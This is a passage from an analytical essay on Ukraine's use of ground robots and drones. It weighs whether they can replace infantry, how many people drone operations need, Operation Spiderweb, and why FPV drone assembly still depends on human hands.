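The drones would need about a 97 per cent chance of stopping each man to have even a 50 per cent chance of stopping all twenty. This calculation assumes that the chances are independent, which they are not, since one crew may spot several men at once. But it shows why a kill zone can stop armoured columns and still let some infantry through. An army willing to lose sixteen men to get four into a village can repeat the tactic until it runs out of men.

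Somebody then has to find those four. In August 2026, at least 15 to 20 Ukrainian soldiers ran across an open field into a forest north of Kupiansk to clear it on foot. The Institute for the Study of War (2026) infers from their freedom of movement that Ukraine had probably suppressed the Russian drones first. Their corps reported clearing two square kilometres.

### Lyptsi, December 2024

The first Ukrainian attack to use ground robots and drones without infantry took place near the village of Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv. A brigade commander gave his drone units a week to prepare it. According to The Counteroffensive's *Inside Ukraine's historic first all-drone assault on Russian positions* (2025), some ground robots carried machine guns and others carried explosives to detonate at their targets. FPV drones, one of them carrying an assault rifle, and heavy bomber drones attacked from above,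 while reconnaissance drones filmed the attack.

An officer who helped plan the attack said that fewer than 100 soldiers took part and launched about 30 drones, or up to three people per drone. Every drone had its own pilot, and the crews rehearsed the assault three times. The attack took an hour or two. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s First Robot-Only Assault* reports that one explosion knocked down enough forest to let the drones overhead see the whole Russian position. Mud caused more trouble than Russian fire. One ground robot got stuck, and another, with a gun turret, bogged down on the way back.

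Infantry moved in straight afterwards to secure the position, and Ukrainian troops still held it two months later. The robots therefore cleared the way for people to take the ground. This account comes mainly from the brigade. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 20, 2024* (2024) relayed the brigade's claim without confirming the date or the positions. According to 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots*, *Wall Street Journal* reporters watched footage that Ukraine provided, and the brigade told them its soldiers had found Russian corpses when they went in. The newspaper counted 50 aerial drones, so the number of machines is also uncertain.

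### Soldiers surrender to robots, summer 2025

In July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade announced that Russian soldiers in the Kharkiv region had surrendered to its robots. Ukrainian infantry had already tried and failed to storm their dugout in a line of trees. Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots* describes how an FPV drone struck first, and then a ground robot carrying three anti-tank mines blew up at the dugout's entrance. As another robot approached, the two surviving Russians held up a cardboard sign saying they wanted to surrender. A small quadcopter flew down and led them away, and they lay face down where its operators could see them.

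The operators had not been trying to take prisoners. Their commander said the main mission was to destroy the shelter and the men inside it (Naber, 2025, *Why Ukraine Remains the World's Most Innovative War Machine*). But the attack happened to meet the conditions for coercion. After the first explosion, the soldiers had every reason to expect a second, and they could avoid it by doing something simple that a camera could check. The operators also held back the robot once they saw the sign. If they had blown it up anyway, the next Russians in that position would have had less reason to surrender.

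Russian soldiers had been surrendering to flying drones since 2022, so the new element was the use of ground robots. Ukraine runs a programme, "I Want to Live", that lets a soldier arrange a surrender by text message and then follow a drone out. Soldiers who surrender this way obey a machine at close range, unlike drivers who avoid a dangerous road. But they obey it only for a short time. The two men near Kharkiv walked to a Ukrainian position, where soldiers took charge of them.

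After the surrender, infantry that had waited 5 kilometres away entered the position and took the tree line in 15 minutes without firing a shot. The brigade's video shows the blast, the sign and the men following the quadcopter, which is fairly strong evidence that the surrender happened. The details come from interviews with the brigade's own soldiers and vary a little between reports. Euromaidan Press puts the robot's charge at about 22 kilograms of TNT, while the Deccan Herald, an Indian newspaper, puts it at 30 kilograms of explosives.

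### One robot at a crossroads

Later that year the same brigade reported that one armed ground robot had held a frontline position for 45 days with no infantry present. The robot, a Droid TW 12.7, covered a crossroads. It has a heavy machine gun and carries 300 rounds, which would last 36 seconds of continuous fire at the typical rate of about 500 rounds a minute. Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026) explains that drones overhead watched for Russians and that the operator fired once they had confirmed a threat. He sat about 10 kilometres away, although Washington Monthly (2026) puts the distance at two and a half miles (4 kilometres).

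For 45 days, the robot drove to its position at the crossroads each day and withdrew under cover each evening, according to Defence Leaders' *Ukrainian Combat Robot Holds Frontline Position for Six Weeks*. People serviced and reloaded it every 48 hours, or about 22 times in all, according to Kirichenko's *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026* (2026). The accounts don't explain what covered the crossroads at night.

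Even so, the gun replaced an infantry team that would otherwise have had to sit at the crossroads, and the brigade says it lost nobody there. The soldiers who changed its batteries and loaded it could work under cover. But a gun that covers a crossroads by day mostly denies it to the enemy, and it cannot search the ditch beside the road or the nearest house.

The evidence is also weaker than for the surrender. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat robot equipped with Browning 12.7 mm heavy machine gun* shows that the story first came out in an interview with the unit's commander conducted by DevDroid, the robot's manufacturer. The brigade's army corps later repeated it. DevDroid sells the robot for $26,000 to $29,000, and the brigade is proud of its record, so both had reason to tell it favorably. None of these accounts cites an outside observer.

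### Zelensky's claim of April 2026

On 13 April 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that unmanned systems alone had taken an enemy position for the first time in the war. The text of his speech, *Every New Ukrainian Development Shortens the Distance to Peace* (President of Ukraine, 2026), says the occupiers surrendered and the operation involved no infantry, but does not say where or when this happened. Melkozerova interviewed the officer in charge, Mykola Zinkevych, and established that Zelensky was referring to the surrender in the summer of 2025. 404 Media thought he might have meant Lyptsi instead.

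The speech therefore added no new case. Zelensky also claimed more than Zinkevych, who told Melkozerova that an infantry assault group entered the position and took control of it. Zelensky's claim is fair as a description of the fight, because no infantry fought in it, but it is wrong about the capture of the ground, because soldiers took it on foot.

He also credited ground robots with more than 22,000 missions in three months, though most probably had little to do with assaults. The Deccan Herald attributes the 9,000 missions of March 2026 to armed robots, but Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s 25th Airborne Brigade moves ground robots from testing to combat* (2026), also citing the Defence Ministry, says the figure includes both combat and supply runs.

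Robots had meanwhile become better at destroying positions. In late February 2026, Russian troops in a school in Kupiansk had hung nets over every window to keep FPV drones out. A Ukrainian unit sent ground robots through a snowstorm at night, steered through radio relays by operators in a distant city. One robot fired rockets to drive the defenders from the windows, and two others blew up in or beside the building. The largest charge weighed more than 500 pounds (227 kilograms), about 150 times what an FPV drone carries. The school collapsed with at least nine soldiers inside, according to the officer who planned the attack, the only source the Deccan Herald names for the result. The robots could do this alone because nobody needed the school afterwards, but they could not have taken it intact.

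### Operation Vivaldi, autumn 2026

Operation Vivaldi, an offensive by Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps north of Lyman in the Donetsk region, used ground robots on a much larger scale. The corps revealed the operation in September 2026. According to Focus' *Без жодного піхотинця* (2026, in Ukrainian), Russian soldiers had infiltrated the area in ones and twos, so much of the area was not behind any clear front line. Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026) reports that the corps announced the end of the operation on 14 October and claimed to have retaken 277 square kilometres.

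Heavy bomber drones dropped some robots about 10 kilometres behind the Russian lines, and the robots drove on from there to blow up their targets. This spared them the slow drive across the kill zone, which RealClearDefense's *Can Robots Bring Maneuver Warfare Back?* (2026) identifies as the hardest part of many missions. TerMIT, a common Ukrainian ground robot, has a top speed of 15 kilometres an hour, so driving 10 kilometres takes at least 40 minutes. Other robots carried a pair of grenade launchers, fired them at Russian positions, then drove into the shelters and exploded. The Russians may have mistaken such attacks for those of a full assault group, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Роботи з гранатометами пішли на штурм* (in Ukrainian), which cites the corps' Telegram channel.

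Robots also cleared mines. According to LB.ua's *Третій армійський корпус першим в світі застосував НРК-розміновувачі у наступі* (2026, in Ukrainian), they opened 30 kilometres of routes in two nights, a job that would have taken two companies of sappers a week. The corps credits robots with removing about 60 per cent of the anti-personnel mines in its sector. Robots also laid mines to keep Russian reserves away, and one crew could mine up to 200 metres of ground in a day.

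People did much of the remaining work. Artillery and aerial drones struck command posts, supply depots and river crossings. Electronic warfare crews jammed Russian reconnaissance drones, and infantry followed the robots into the villages. The corps commander, Andriy Biletsky, said that drones and ground robots always go ahead of the infantry during an assault. He also said that some Russian units surrendered in groups, along with their officers and drone pilots.

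All these figures come from the corps, and they don't show how much of the success was due to robots. Jamming may have mattered more, since ground robots are easy targets for any drone that can see them. The recaptured villages are better evidence that the offensive as a whole worked. They show that an army can attack across a kill zone if it first blinds the enemy's drones, and that robots can do some of the most dangerous jobs in such an attack.

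### Twenty-eight robots near Lyman

Two weeks after the corps declared Vivaldi over, it may have attempted a bolder attack with ground robots. Russian Telegram channels reported that 28 of them had attacked Russian positions near Lyman, and a Ukrainian website dated the attack to 28 October 2026. According to the Russian count in Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*, eighteen robots each carried two anti-tank grenade launchers, two had automatic grenade launchers, and eight were packed with explosives.

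According to the Russian account, reconnaissance drones spotted the robots, and FPV drones and bombers then stopped them. The independent Conflict Intelligence Team linked the footage to the Lyman sector. But the number of robots and the result come only from Russian sources, who had reason to report a victory. By 6 November the Ukrainian command had not confirmed the attack. Defence24 notes that it was also unclear whether the ground robots attacked alone or with Ukrainian infantry or aerial drones.

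Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, accepts that the Russian drones won but thinks it won't matter much, because Ukraine has tens of thousands more on the way and a later attack could succeed. It could, but the defender can also send more machines, and its machines are cheaper. A ground robot costs between $10,000 and $30,000. At Jajcay's figure of about $500 for each FPV sortie, a defender could send 20 to 60 drones for the price of one robot. FPV drones are also several times faster than ground robots. More robots would therefore help most if the attackers could also jam or shoot down the drones sent against them, as the corps says it did during Vivaldi.

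### What holding and governing still ask of people

After the Russians left the tree line near Kharkiv, somebody had to check the dugout, guard the prisoners and stay there. Taking a village also means dealing with houses, water pipes and residents. Some of this work needs dexterity, some needs a person's judgement, and some needs only a guard who stays in place.

| Task | What needs dexterity | What needs judgement or presence |
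|---|---|---|
| Keeping robots in action | Changing batteries, reloading guns, soldering broken parts | Deciding when to pull a robot back |
| Clearing mines | Disarming booby traps, lifting mines out of rubble | Deciding when a street is safe for residents |
| Searching buildings | Opening doors and cupboards, moving furniture | Telling a hidden soldier from a frightened resident |
| Guarding prisoners | Searching them, tying their hands, dressing their wounds | Staying with them, and deciding what to do if one runs |
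| Policing | Holding a suspect without injuring him | Questioning witnesses, deciding whom to arrest |
| Restoring services | Mending pumps and cables | Deciding which streets get water first |

Remote operators could make many of the judgements needed to hold ground. An officer in another city can question a resident through a camera and a loudspeaker, and software may eventually do some of the questioning. But dexterity is needed on the spot, because an operator who decides to search a cupboard still needs something in the room that can open it.

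Force can sometimes replace dexterity, if the user accepts the damage. A robot can clear a path by setting off the mines in it, and an explosive charge can open a door. This works in an assault, but an occupying force that blows up each house to find out who is inside will destroy the village it is trying to govern. Clearing a route for troops is also easier than making a village safe, because soldiers can keep to the cleared path and accept some risk, while a family needs its whole garden to be free of mines.

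An operator can also use threats to make people do some of the physical tasks a drone cannot. The soldiers near Kharkiv walked into captivity on their own, and an operator could order one prisoner to search another, though he would have to trust the searcher and keep watching. A small quadcopter flies for about half an hour on a battery, so watching a prisoner for a day would take about 48 flights, with a battery change for each. A ground robot could stay in place much longer, but according to the Deccan Herald, most ground robots in Ukraine last only about 24 hours before their batteries die or the enemy destroys them. Soldiers must then go forward to hold the position, or at least to replace the batteries.

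Battery changes are probably the easiest of these tasks to automate, because an engineer can design the battery and its socket to suit a simple machine. Searching homes is harder to automate because nobody can redesign every cupboard in a village, so it seems likely to need people, or much better robot hands, long after armed robots can recharge without help.

A robot among civilians may also harm people it has no reason to attack, and more dexterity would not solve that problem. Olena Kryzhanivska told Washington Technology that Ukrainians oppose letting ground robots decide whom to kill, because children and elderly people still live where the army fights.

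### Whether robots can replace infantry

Most Ukrainians who work with ground robots say the machines cannot replace infantry. Kirichenko argued in January 2026 that when small groups of Russians infiltrate a town, soldiers have to clear and hold it. He also cited Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, who said robots were already getting some soldiers off the front line but could not yet replace people at scale. RAND's commentary adds that wheels and tracks cannot cross ground that a person can climb or wade through, and that a remotely steered robot needs a link that jamming, weather or terrain can break.

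Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general, argues that Ukraine is fighting the first generation of "robotic ground combat", in which large numbers of ground robots take part in everything from reconnaissance to close combat (Ryan 2026). In 2018 he predicted that armies would use tens of thousands of robots by mid-century. In April 2026, Zelensky ordered 50,000 ground robots for Ukraine's forces alone, and Ryan admits that the change has come faster than he expected.

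But Ryan describes robots working alongside soldiers and older weapons, and notes that the corps' own videos show robots joining combined operations without totally replacing them. His article opens with a line from a later piece that Kirichenko co-wrote, which says infantry wins wars and robots go first to protect it. The two men therefore differ mainly in emphasis. Kirichenko's January article stresses what robots cannot do, while Ryan stresses how quickly they are gaining new abilities.

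The operations since January support Ryan's view of attacking. Robots now breach minefields, raid the enemy's rear and draw fire that would otherwise hit soldiers. Zinkevych wanted them to replace up to 30 per cent of personnel in the hardest sectors during 2026, which would be a large change even if most infantry stayed. The same operations support Kirichenko's view of clearing and holding ground. At Lyptsi and near Kharkiv, infantry went in as soon as the fighting stopped, and during Vivaldi they followed the robots. The robot at the crossroads came closest to holding ground by itself, but it went back under cover every evening.

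Robots have also moved soldiers further from danger without removing the need for them. According to RAND's commentary, remotely operated machines don't drastically reduce the number of people an army needs. No Ukrainian unit has claimed that robots took, searched and held a position for weeks, with machines changing the batteries and no infantry waiting nearby. That would be clearer evidence that robots had replaced soldiers.

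## The people who launch, supply and repair the drones

Unmanned systems have done little to reduce the number of people an army needs, partly because they take so many people to run. Ukraine and Russia each have tens of thousands of people in drone units, and many of them never fly a drone. They drive vans, charge batteries, mount explosives and work out why a drone will not start.

### A drone crew's day

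An FPV team usually has three to six members, only one of whom flies the drone. According to RSI Europe, the navigator leads the team, takes target data from an operations centre and turns them into simple directions for the pilot, such as "to the right of that tree". Soldiers on the ground are hard to see through a narrow FPV camera, so the pilot may hit a target he never saw directly. An explosives engineer mounts the charge and connects the drone's systems. The job notice *FPV crew navigator*, from Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch of the armed forces, also lists studying terrain and routes beforehand, recording the results and keeping the logs among the navigator's duties.

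The jobs overlap at the launch position. Isegoria's *It really depends on how skillful the pilot is* (2025), a blog post, quotes a member of Ukraine's Typhoon drone unit who says FPV pilots have to be a bit like engineers and should be able to work out why a drone failed or crashed and get it flying again.

The number of flights a team makes in a day varies enormously. Jajcay's team took about fifteen minutes from request to impact, so it could have managed four flights an hour in ideal conditions. StrategyPage's *Drone Operators and Losses* says a team can use dozens of drones on a busy day, which is possible at that pace, but such days must be rare. Ukraine has 25,000 to 40,000 active combat drone pilots, according to Kyiv Post's *So Where Does Ukraine Get So Many ‘Ace’ Drone Pilots From?* Split equally among them, the roughly 450,000 FPV launches of June 2026 would come to 11 to 18 per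 pilot, or about one every two or three days. Some of these pilots fly only reconnaissance drones or bombers, so the FPV pilots flew more often on average.

A team that launches thirty drones of 3 kilograms each on a busy day has to carry 90 kilograms of equipment, none of which comes back. If each battery holds 150 watt-hours, the team also needs 4.5 kilowatt-hours of electricity, so somebody has to run a generator or bring charged batteries from the rear.

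StrategyPage calls resupply the most dangerous job, because everyone in the open is a target. The crew that CEPA followed packed its gear into a van, raced towards the front, then jumped out and ran for cover. Russian drones had dropped mines on the roads, and some FPV drones lay on the ground, ready to strike passing traffic. Once under cover, the soldiers had to load an anti-tank mine onto their own drone by hand. UNITED24 Media reports that many units lose up to two vehicles a month to Russian FPV drones, and that some of these vehicles are hit 10 to 15 kilometres from the front.

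### The workshop behind the crew

Drones that a crew cannot fix in its dugout need a workshop. The Unmanned Systems Forces advertise for an "FPV Drone Lab Engineer" and classify the post as non-combat. For another drone job, the Ukrainian Land Forces want someone who can assemble, configure and test FPV drones and who has used Betaflight, the flight software that keeps the drone stable, and BLHeli, which runs on the small circuit boards that drive the motors. If a technician fits different motors or a heavier battery, the old settings may make the drone shake or respond sluggishly.

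Changing those settings takes a keyboard, and software could probably learn to do much of it. Radios are more awkward. When the enemy jams one frequency, a technician can switch to any other that the radio already supports, but a bigger change may need a new radio module and a new antenna. The simplest antennas are a quarter of a wavelength long:

L = c / 4f

where c is the speed of light and f is the frequency. At 900 megahertz that comes to 8.3 centimetres, and at 700 megahertz to 10.7. A program might choose the better frequency within seconds, but somebody still has to fit the longer antenna.

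Faulty deliveries add to the work. If a quarter of new drones fail, as they did in Jajcay's unit, a unit that wants to launch thirty a day has to test forty and deal with ten that don't work. At an hour each, those ten would take one technician more than a full working day.

### The size of the drone forces

About 80,000 people work in Ukraine's drone programme, according to the Kyiv Post, which warns that the figures are imprecise. The newspaper puts the Unmanned Systems Forces at about 15,000, though it is unclear whether this means pilots or all staff. Most other crews serve in ordinary brigades.

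Russia had 80,000 soldiers in drone units at the start of 2026 and planned to have 165,000 by the end of the year and 200,000 by 2030, according to Ukrainian intelligence cited in Forces News' *Drone kills*. The 2026 target is more than twice the full-time strength of the British Army. Ukrainian intelligence may be wrong about Russia's plans, and the Russian and Ukrainian totals may not include the same jobs. But both armies have responded to better drones by recruiting more people to work with them.

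Ukraine is badly short of soldiers. *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that analysts put the shortfall at 300,000 and that many frontline units have only 50 to 60 per cent of the soldiers they should have. In some sectors, no more than 12 fighters hold 5 to 10 kilometres of front.

Commanders think the drone units are worth the staff they need. Robert Brovdi, who leads the Unmanned Systems Forces, says they cause more than a third of Russian losses, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian drones killing Russian troops faster than Moscow can replace them*. ArmyInform's *Russia loses more than it mobilizes* (2026) gives a similar share for January 2026, when his forces struck 9,387 of the roughly 29,700 Russian soldiers that all Ukrainian drone units claimed to have struck. If 15,000 is their whole staff, they struck about 0.6 soldiers per member that month, compared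 with 0.3 for everyone else in the drone programme. Critics say Brovdi's units have had more resources than others, which might explain much of the difference. Brovdi also credits the pilots' support, saying that for a pilot to make a kill, "a whole machine must work behind him".

New members also take time to train. Estimates differ because they describe different levels of skill:

- The Kyiv Post says novices become competent pilots in one to two months.
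- The Typhoon member says reaching even beginner level takes at least three.
- A senior sergeant in the 77th Airmobile Brigade told Kyiv Post's *World’s Best Combat Drone Pilots* that a new trainee needs about 90 days of combat flying to become decent.

At any of these rates, training another 85,000 Russians would be a large undertaking, although many of them would not be pilots.

### How many people keep one Predator or Reaper in the air

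American records describe the staff behind a drone in more detail. The Predator and its successor, the Reaper, are large reusable aircraft, which the US Air Force organises into combat air patrols, each keeping one aircraft in the air almost continuously. GAO's *Actions Needed to Strengthen Management of Unmanned Aerial System Pilots* (2014), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, states that one patrol requires about four aircraft, three near the war and one at home for training.

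The Air Force wanted ten pilots for each round-the-clock patrol. Each pilot would fly 16.8 hours a week and have time left for briefings, training and paperwork. Patrols usually had between seven and 8.5 pilots, and sometimes only six, who would each have flown 28 hours a week. Even ten was probably too few, because the Air Force study behind that number left out the work of launching and landing the aircraft.

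Pilots are a small part of the staff needed for a drone patrol. *RPA community launches 65th combat air patrol* (Kelsey, 2014) puts the total for one patrol at up to 180 people. A few years earlier, the Air Force's chief of staff had raised his estimate from about 140 to about 170, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Looking for 65 in 2013*. A graphic in The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area* (2015) lists the jobs for a 24-hour patrol, which add up to 212 people.

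| Job | People |
|---|---|
| Pilots | 14 |
| Sensor operators | 14 |
| Mission coordinators | 10 |
| Maintenance | 77 |
| Video and signals intelligence | 42 |
| Weapons tactics | 16 |
| Leadership | 39 |

Maintenance staff outnumber pilots by more than five to one. Small crews overseas launch and land the aircraft, while pilots in the United States fly the missions by satellite. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Behind the Scenes With Predator* reports that 61 American and three British airmen maintained the Predators around the clock at Balad in Iraq. Long flights added to their work by wearing out the aircraft.

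The Congressional Budget Office's *The U.S. Military's Force Structure* (2021) assigns 380 military personnel to a notional squadron of 12 Reapers, or 1,020 including the squadron's share of support and administration. Twelve aircraft can sustain three patrols, so each aircraft aloft requires about 127 people, or 340 with support and administration. A squadron of 12 F-16 fighters has 420 personnel, excluding support and administration. Taking the pilot out of the cockpit therefore saves few people, although Reapers also spend far longer in the air.

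An FPV team looks tiny by comparison, with three to six people for one drone aloft. But this leaves out the reconnaissance crew, the workshop, the drivers and everyone who is off duty. A fairer comparison would divide the whole drone programme by the average number of drones in the air. If each of the 450,000 FPV drones launched in June 2026 flew for 15 minutes, they spent 112,500 hours in the air. June has 720 hours, so about 156 were aloft at any moment:

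80,000 ÷ 156 ≈ 510 people per FPV drone aloft.

| What the count includes | People per aircraft aloft |
|---|---|
| One FPV team during a flight | 3–6 |
| Ukraine's whole drone programme, FPV flights only | about 510 |
| Reaper squadron, direct personnel | 127 |
| Predator or Reaper patrol, according to Kelsey | up to 180 |
| Predator or Reaper patrol, from the Guardian's list of jobs | 212 |
| Reaper squadron with support and administration | 340 |

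The figure of 510 is too high, because many of the 80,000 fly reconnaissance drones and bombers, whose hours the calculation leaves out. Time aloft is also a poor measure of a weapon meant to blow up after a few minutes. Ukrainian forces claimed more than 181,000 targets in May 2026, over two for every person in the drone programme, and no Reaper squadron comes close to that rate. FPV drones are cheap and deadly, but they still need many people to operate and support them.

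### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025, the roofs of wooden cabins on trucks near several Russian air bases opened by remote control, and 117 small drones flew out to attack bombers. Nobody had to be there to handle the drones at launch, but the preparation had taken more than a year and a half.

Operation Spiderweb began in the autumn of 2023 with a call from Zelensky to Vasyl Maliuk, the head of Ukraine's security service, according to Nasha Niva's *Ukrainian operation "Spiderweb" could have failed at the last minute*. Ukrainian agents then set up a haulage company in the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, according to Maliuk's account in the Security Service of Ukraine's *‘Spider Web’ is the result of a unique symbiosis*. The agents rented offices and warehouses near the local branch of the FSB, Russia's security service, and bought five trucks. They hired drivers to carry ordinary cargo, which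 made the company look genuine.

Other people smuggled about 150 drones into Russia, according to CSIS's *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*. A married couple, Artem and Kateryna Tymofeev, assembled the components there, according to RBC-Ukraine, which cites a *Wall Street Journal* investigation. Solar panels and large batteries kept the drones charged in their cabins, because the attack might have taken place in winter, at temperatures below minus 40.

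The plan nearly failed in its last days, when one of the drivers found the drones in his cargo. The agents told him that he was carrying hunting cabins with drones for tracking animals. He believed them, sent a photograph of the cabin with its roof in place, and drove on. The Russian drivers did essential physical work for an attack on their own country, and CSIS describes them as unwitting.

One truck never reached its target, a fifth air base called Ukrainka. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* reports that munitions exploded on the way. If each of the five trucks carried 30 drones, the lost truck would explain most of the gap between the 150 drones sent and the 117 that took off.

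People also flew the drones. According to UNITED24 Media, the security service's best pilots gathered at a control point and steered by live video over Russian mobile networks. The agents in Russia had already left the country. The service's two accounts differ on the damage. *SSU carries out historic special operation in russia's rear* says 41 aircraft were "hit", while the later account says they were destroyed. UNITED24 Media notes that the damage figures are disputed, but the attack is widely seen as a major blow to Russia's bomber fleet.

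Spiderweb is the best-documented combat use of automated charging and launching. The attackers still had to handle the drones themselves, but the equipment let them do this early and be far away when the drones took off. Each cabin could launch its drones only once.

### Supplies and casualties by ground robot

Ground robots have taken over more routine work in combat. They carried out more than 9,000 combat and supply missions in March 2026, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence's *Over 9,000 frontline missions in March* (2026). Combat missions were probably a small part of the total. For January, the ministry gave a figure of more than 7,500 combat and supply missions, then repeated that figure in a later count that covered only supply and medical evacuation, as reported in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robot Army Has Already Completed 50,000 Battlefield Missions This Year* (2026). The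 two descriptions cannot both be exact, but they make sense if few of the missions were attacks.

The ministry's total for the first quarter is nearly 24,500 missions, whereas *Number of ground drone missions on battlefield rose to 9,000 in March* (Levytska, 2026) gives about 21,500. Subtracting the January and March missions leaves about 8,000 for February using the ministry's total, or 5,000 using Levytska's. The ministry's total is more plausible because 8,000 fits a steady rise, while 5,000 would mean a sharp and unexplained drop in February.

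Use of ground robots kept growing in the spring, reaching more than 14,000 missions in May. The number of units with them rose from 67 in November 2025 to 167 in March and 230 by June. The ministry encourages their use with the same kind of points it awards for strikes, although the Delta system issues the points only after someone verifies the results.

Ground robots handle 70 per cent of one brigade's frontline supplies, according to a Ukrainian colonel cited by the Lowy Institute. A soldier said his unit had used a single TerMIT robot for 18 trips in a month. It was on the move for 88.5 hours, or nearly five hours a trip. That is slow, but going on foot can be much worse. *Ukraine turns old BTR into rolling bomb* (Mukhina, 2026) mentions a soldier who once walked for days under drone surveillance to fetch ammunition.

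A robot takes over the crossing, the dangerous part of such a journey. People still load the crates at one end and unload them at the other, and someone has to lift a badly wounded man on board. He may then travel for hours with nobody beside him to tighten a tourniquet or clear his airway.

### Launching, charging and steering from a distance

Remote piloting has been used in combat longer than any of the other methods. American pilots have flown Predators from another continent for more than two decades, and the Ukrainian crews that attacked the school in Kupiansk steered their ground robots from a distant city. Distance protects the pilot and lets one person work on several fronts in a week, but it saves little labour at the launch site, because somebody there still has to prepare the machine.

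Automated battery swapping is further from use in combat. Civilian companies sell stations that change a drone's battery after it lands on a prepared pad. Customers use them to inspect industrial sites and patrol fences, where drones return undamaged and the stations don't come under fire. The stations have no comparable record in combat. The robot that held a crossroads for 45 days still relied on people for its batteries.

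| Job | Use so far | What people still do by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Driving supplies and wounded across the kill zone | Combat, thousands of times a month | Load, unload, lift and treat the wounded |
| Piloting from another city or country | Combat, routinely | Prepare the machine at the launch site |
| Launching from a closed container | Combat, in Spiderweb | Assemble, arm and load the drones |
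| Recharging without a crew | Combat, in Spiderweb | Wire and install the equipment |
| Swapping batteries by machine | Civilian sites | Maintain the station |
| Sentry drones that take off by themselves | Planned by The Fourth Law | Install and service them |

Automatic stations also suit reusable drones better than single-use ones. A reconnaissance drone may use the same pad hundreds of times, so a station that saves two minutes of work per flight could pay for itself. An FPV drone uses its launcher once and then explodes, so somebody has to refill the launcher by hand. A bigger container would need refilling less often, but each refill would take more work.

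### The work that still needs hands

Some of the remaining jobs are repetitive, and engineers could make them easier for machines. If every robot carried the same crate on the same rails, a simple loader could move it, as a forklift moves a pallet. Pilots could receive drones that need no adjustment before take-off. Armies have good reason to want this, because the longer crews spend outside with a drone, the more likely Russian or Ukrainian observers are to find them.

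Standard parts would help less when something goes wrong. A ground robot stuck in mud needs somebody to dig it out or hook a cable to it, and the conditions differ each time. Casualties vary in size, and the person who loads one onto a narrow platform may have to avoid jarring a broken leg. Mounting a charge is fiddly, and a mistake can kill the crew, so even a fairly good robot hand might not be good enough.

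Repair may be the last of these jobs to be automated. A technician has to work out whether a drone failed because of the battery, the receiver, a motor or a cracked solder joint, usually by wiggling a connector, swapping a part or touching a motor to see if it is hot. Software can suggest what to check next and may already contain more knowledge of electronics than most of the soldiers doing the work have, but somebody still has to open the drone and hold the wire in place while the solder cools.

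## The people who build the drones

Machines make most of the parts for FPV drones, but people still do nearly all of the assembly. Some work for companies that build thousands of drones a day, while others are volunteers. OPB's *Ukraine’s DIY drone makers are helping fighters on the front lines* (2025) describes a workshop in a basement flat in Kyiv, whose owner knew of at least 15 others like it in the city.

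### From parts to a finished drone

An FPV drone has a frame, four motors with propellers, a camera, a battery, a video transmitter, a radio receiver, and circuit boards that control flight and drive the motors. People do more of the work by hand as these parts get closer to being a finished drone.

| Part or stage | Mostly machine work | Mostly handwork |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | Cutting carbon-fibre sheet | Bolting the pieces together |
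| Circuit boards | Placing and soldering small components | Loading the machines, correcting faults |
| Motors | Winding coils | Fixing motors to the frame |
| Camera | Making the image sensor | Mounting and connecting it |
| Battery pack | Making the cells | Joining cells, adding leads, wrapping |
| Wiring | Cutting wire to length | Placing and soldering each wire |
| Final assembly | Very little | Nearly everything |
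| Testing | Software checks | Inspection, test flights, repairs |
| Transport | None | Packing, loading, driving |

Circuit boards suit machines best. Their components come on reels of tape, all facing the same way, so a machine can pick them off and set thousands an hour on a flat board. An oven then melts the solder under all of them at once. TAF Industries, one of Ukraine's largest FPV makers, has planned a line to make more than 250,000 electronic products a month and provide over 100 jobs, according to dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site. If 100 people each worked 160 hours a month, each product would take

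100 × 160 ÷ 250,000 = 0.064 hours

of human work, or just under four minutes. A drone with four such boards would therefore contain about a quarter of an hour of labour before anyone began to assemble it.

In a drone motor, current flows through coils of copper wire wound on a steel core and turns a ring of magnets. The wire is flexible, but the winding machine keeps it tight, so its position is always predictable. EU Motors (2026), a company with automated factories in Poland and Florida, says it can make 100,000 motors a month, though it expected to make only a little over 350,000 in 2026. Weber (2026) reports in *U.S. Army Invests in New Assembly Technology to Boost Drone Production* that the US Army has a new line in Pennsylvania that can make 500,000 a year. At four motors per drone, the two operations at full capacity could together equip 425,000 drones a year, about a seventh of the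 FPV drones that Ukraine built in 2025.

Machines also do much of the work on frames. DroneXL (2025) reports that a robot arm on a Chinese military drone production line drills holes twice as fast as skilled technicians and spoils none. The figures come from the state-owned developer, but one would expect a robot to be good at drilling a rigid part at fixed points.

People then assemble the finished parts. At Quantum Frontline Industries, a German-Ukrainian plant near Munich, RFE/RL saw workers welding and assembling at metal tables while others used laptops to test cameras and guidance systems. A technician at a workshop in western Ukraine told Fox News that he built hundreds of drone components a day.

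### Why people still do the wiring

A motor is rigid, so a robot holding one can work out where its screw holes are. Its three wires may point anywhere, and they move when something touches them. An FPV drone has four motors, so twelve wires each have to reach their own metal pad, a few millimetres wide, and stay still while the solder melts and sets. If the assembler swaps two of a motor's wires, the motor spins backwards. The battery, camera and radio need connections too, and all the wires have to stay clear of the propellers.

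People quickly learn to assemble FPV drones, though most robot hands available in 2026 could not do the wiring. Vyriy, a large Ukrainian FPV maker, opened a free school for assemblers, open to anyone, because the industry had a "critical shortage of workers", according to Mezha's *VYRIY company launches school for training FPV drone assemblers*. Militarnyi's *VYRIY Launches Free School to Train Drone Industry Specialists* reports that the course takes five days at four hours a day. A novice can therefore learn to build an FPV drone in 20 hours, while learning to fly one takes a month or more.

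A company could avoid the need for a good robot hand by designing a machine for one particular drone. Whether that pays depends on how many drones it makes before the design changes. Suppose that tooling and programming cost F for each design, and that the machine saves s hours of labour per drone at an hourly wage w. The company gets its money back after

N = F ÷ (s × w)

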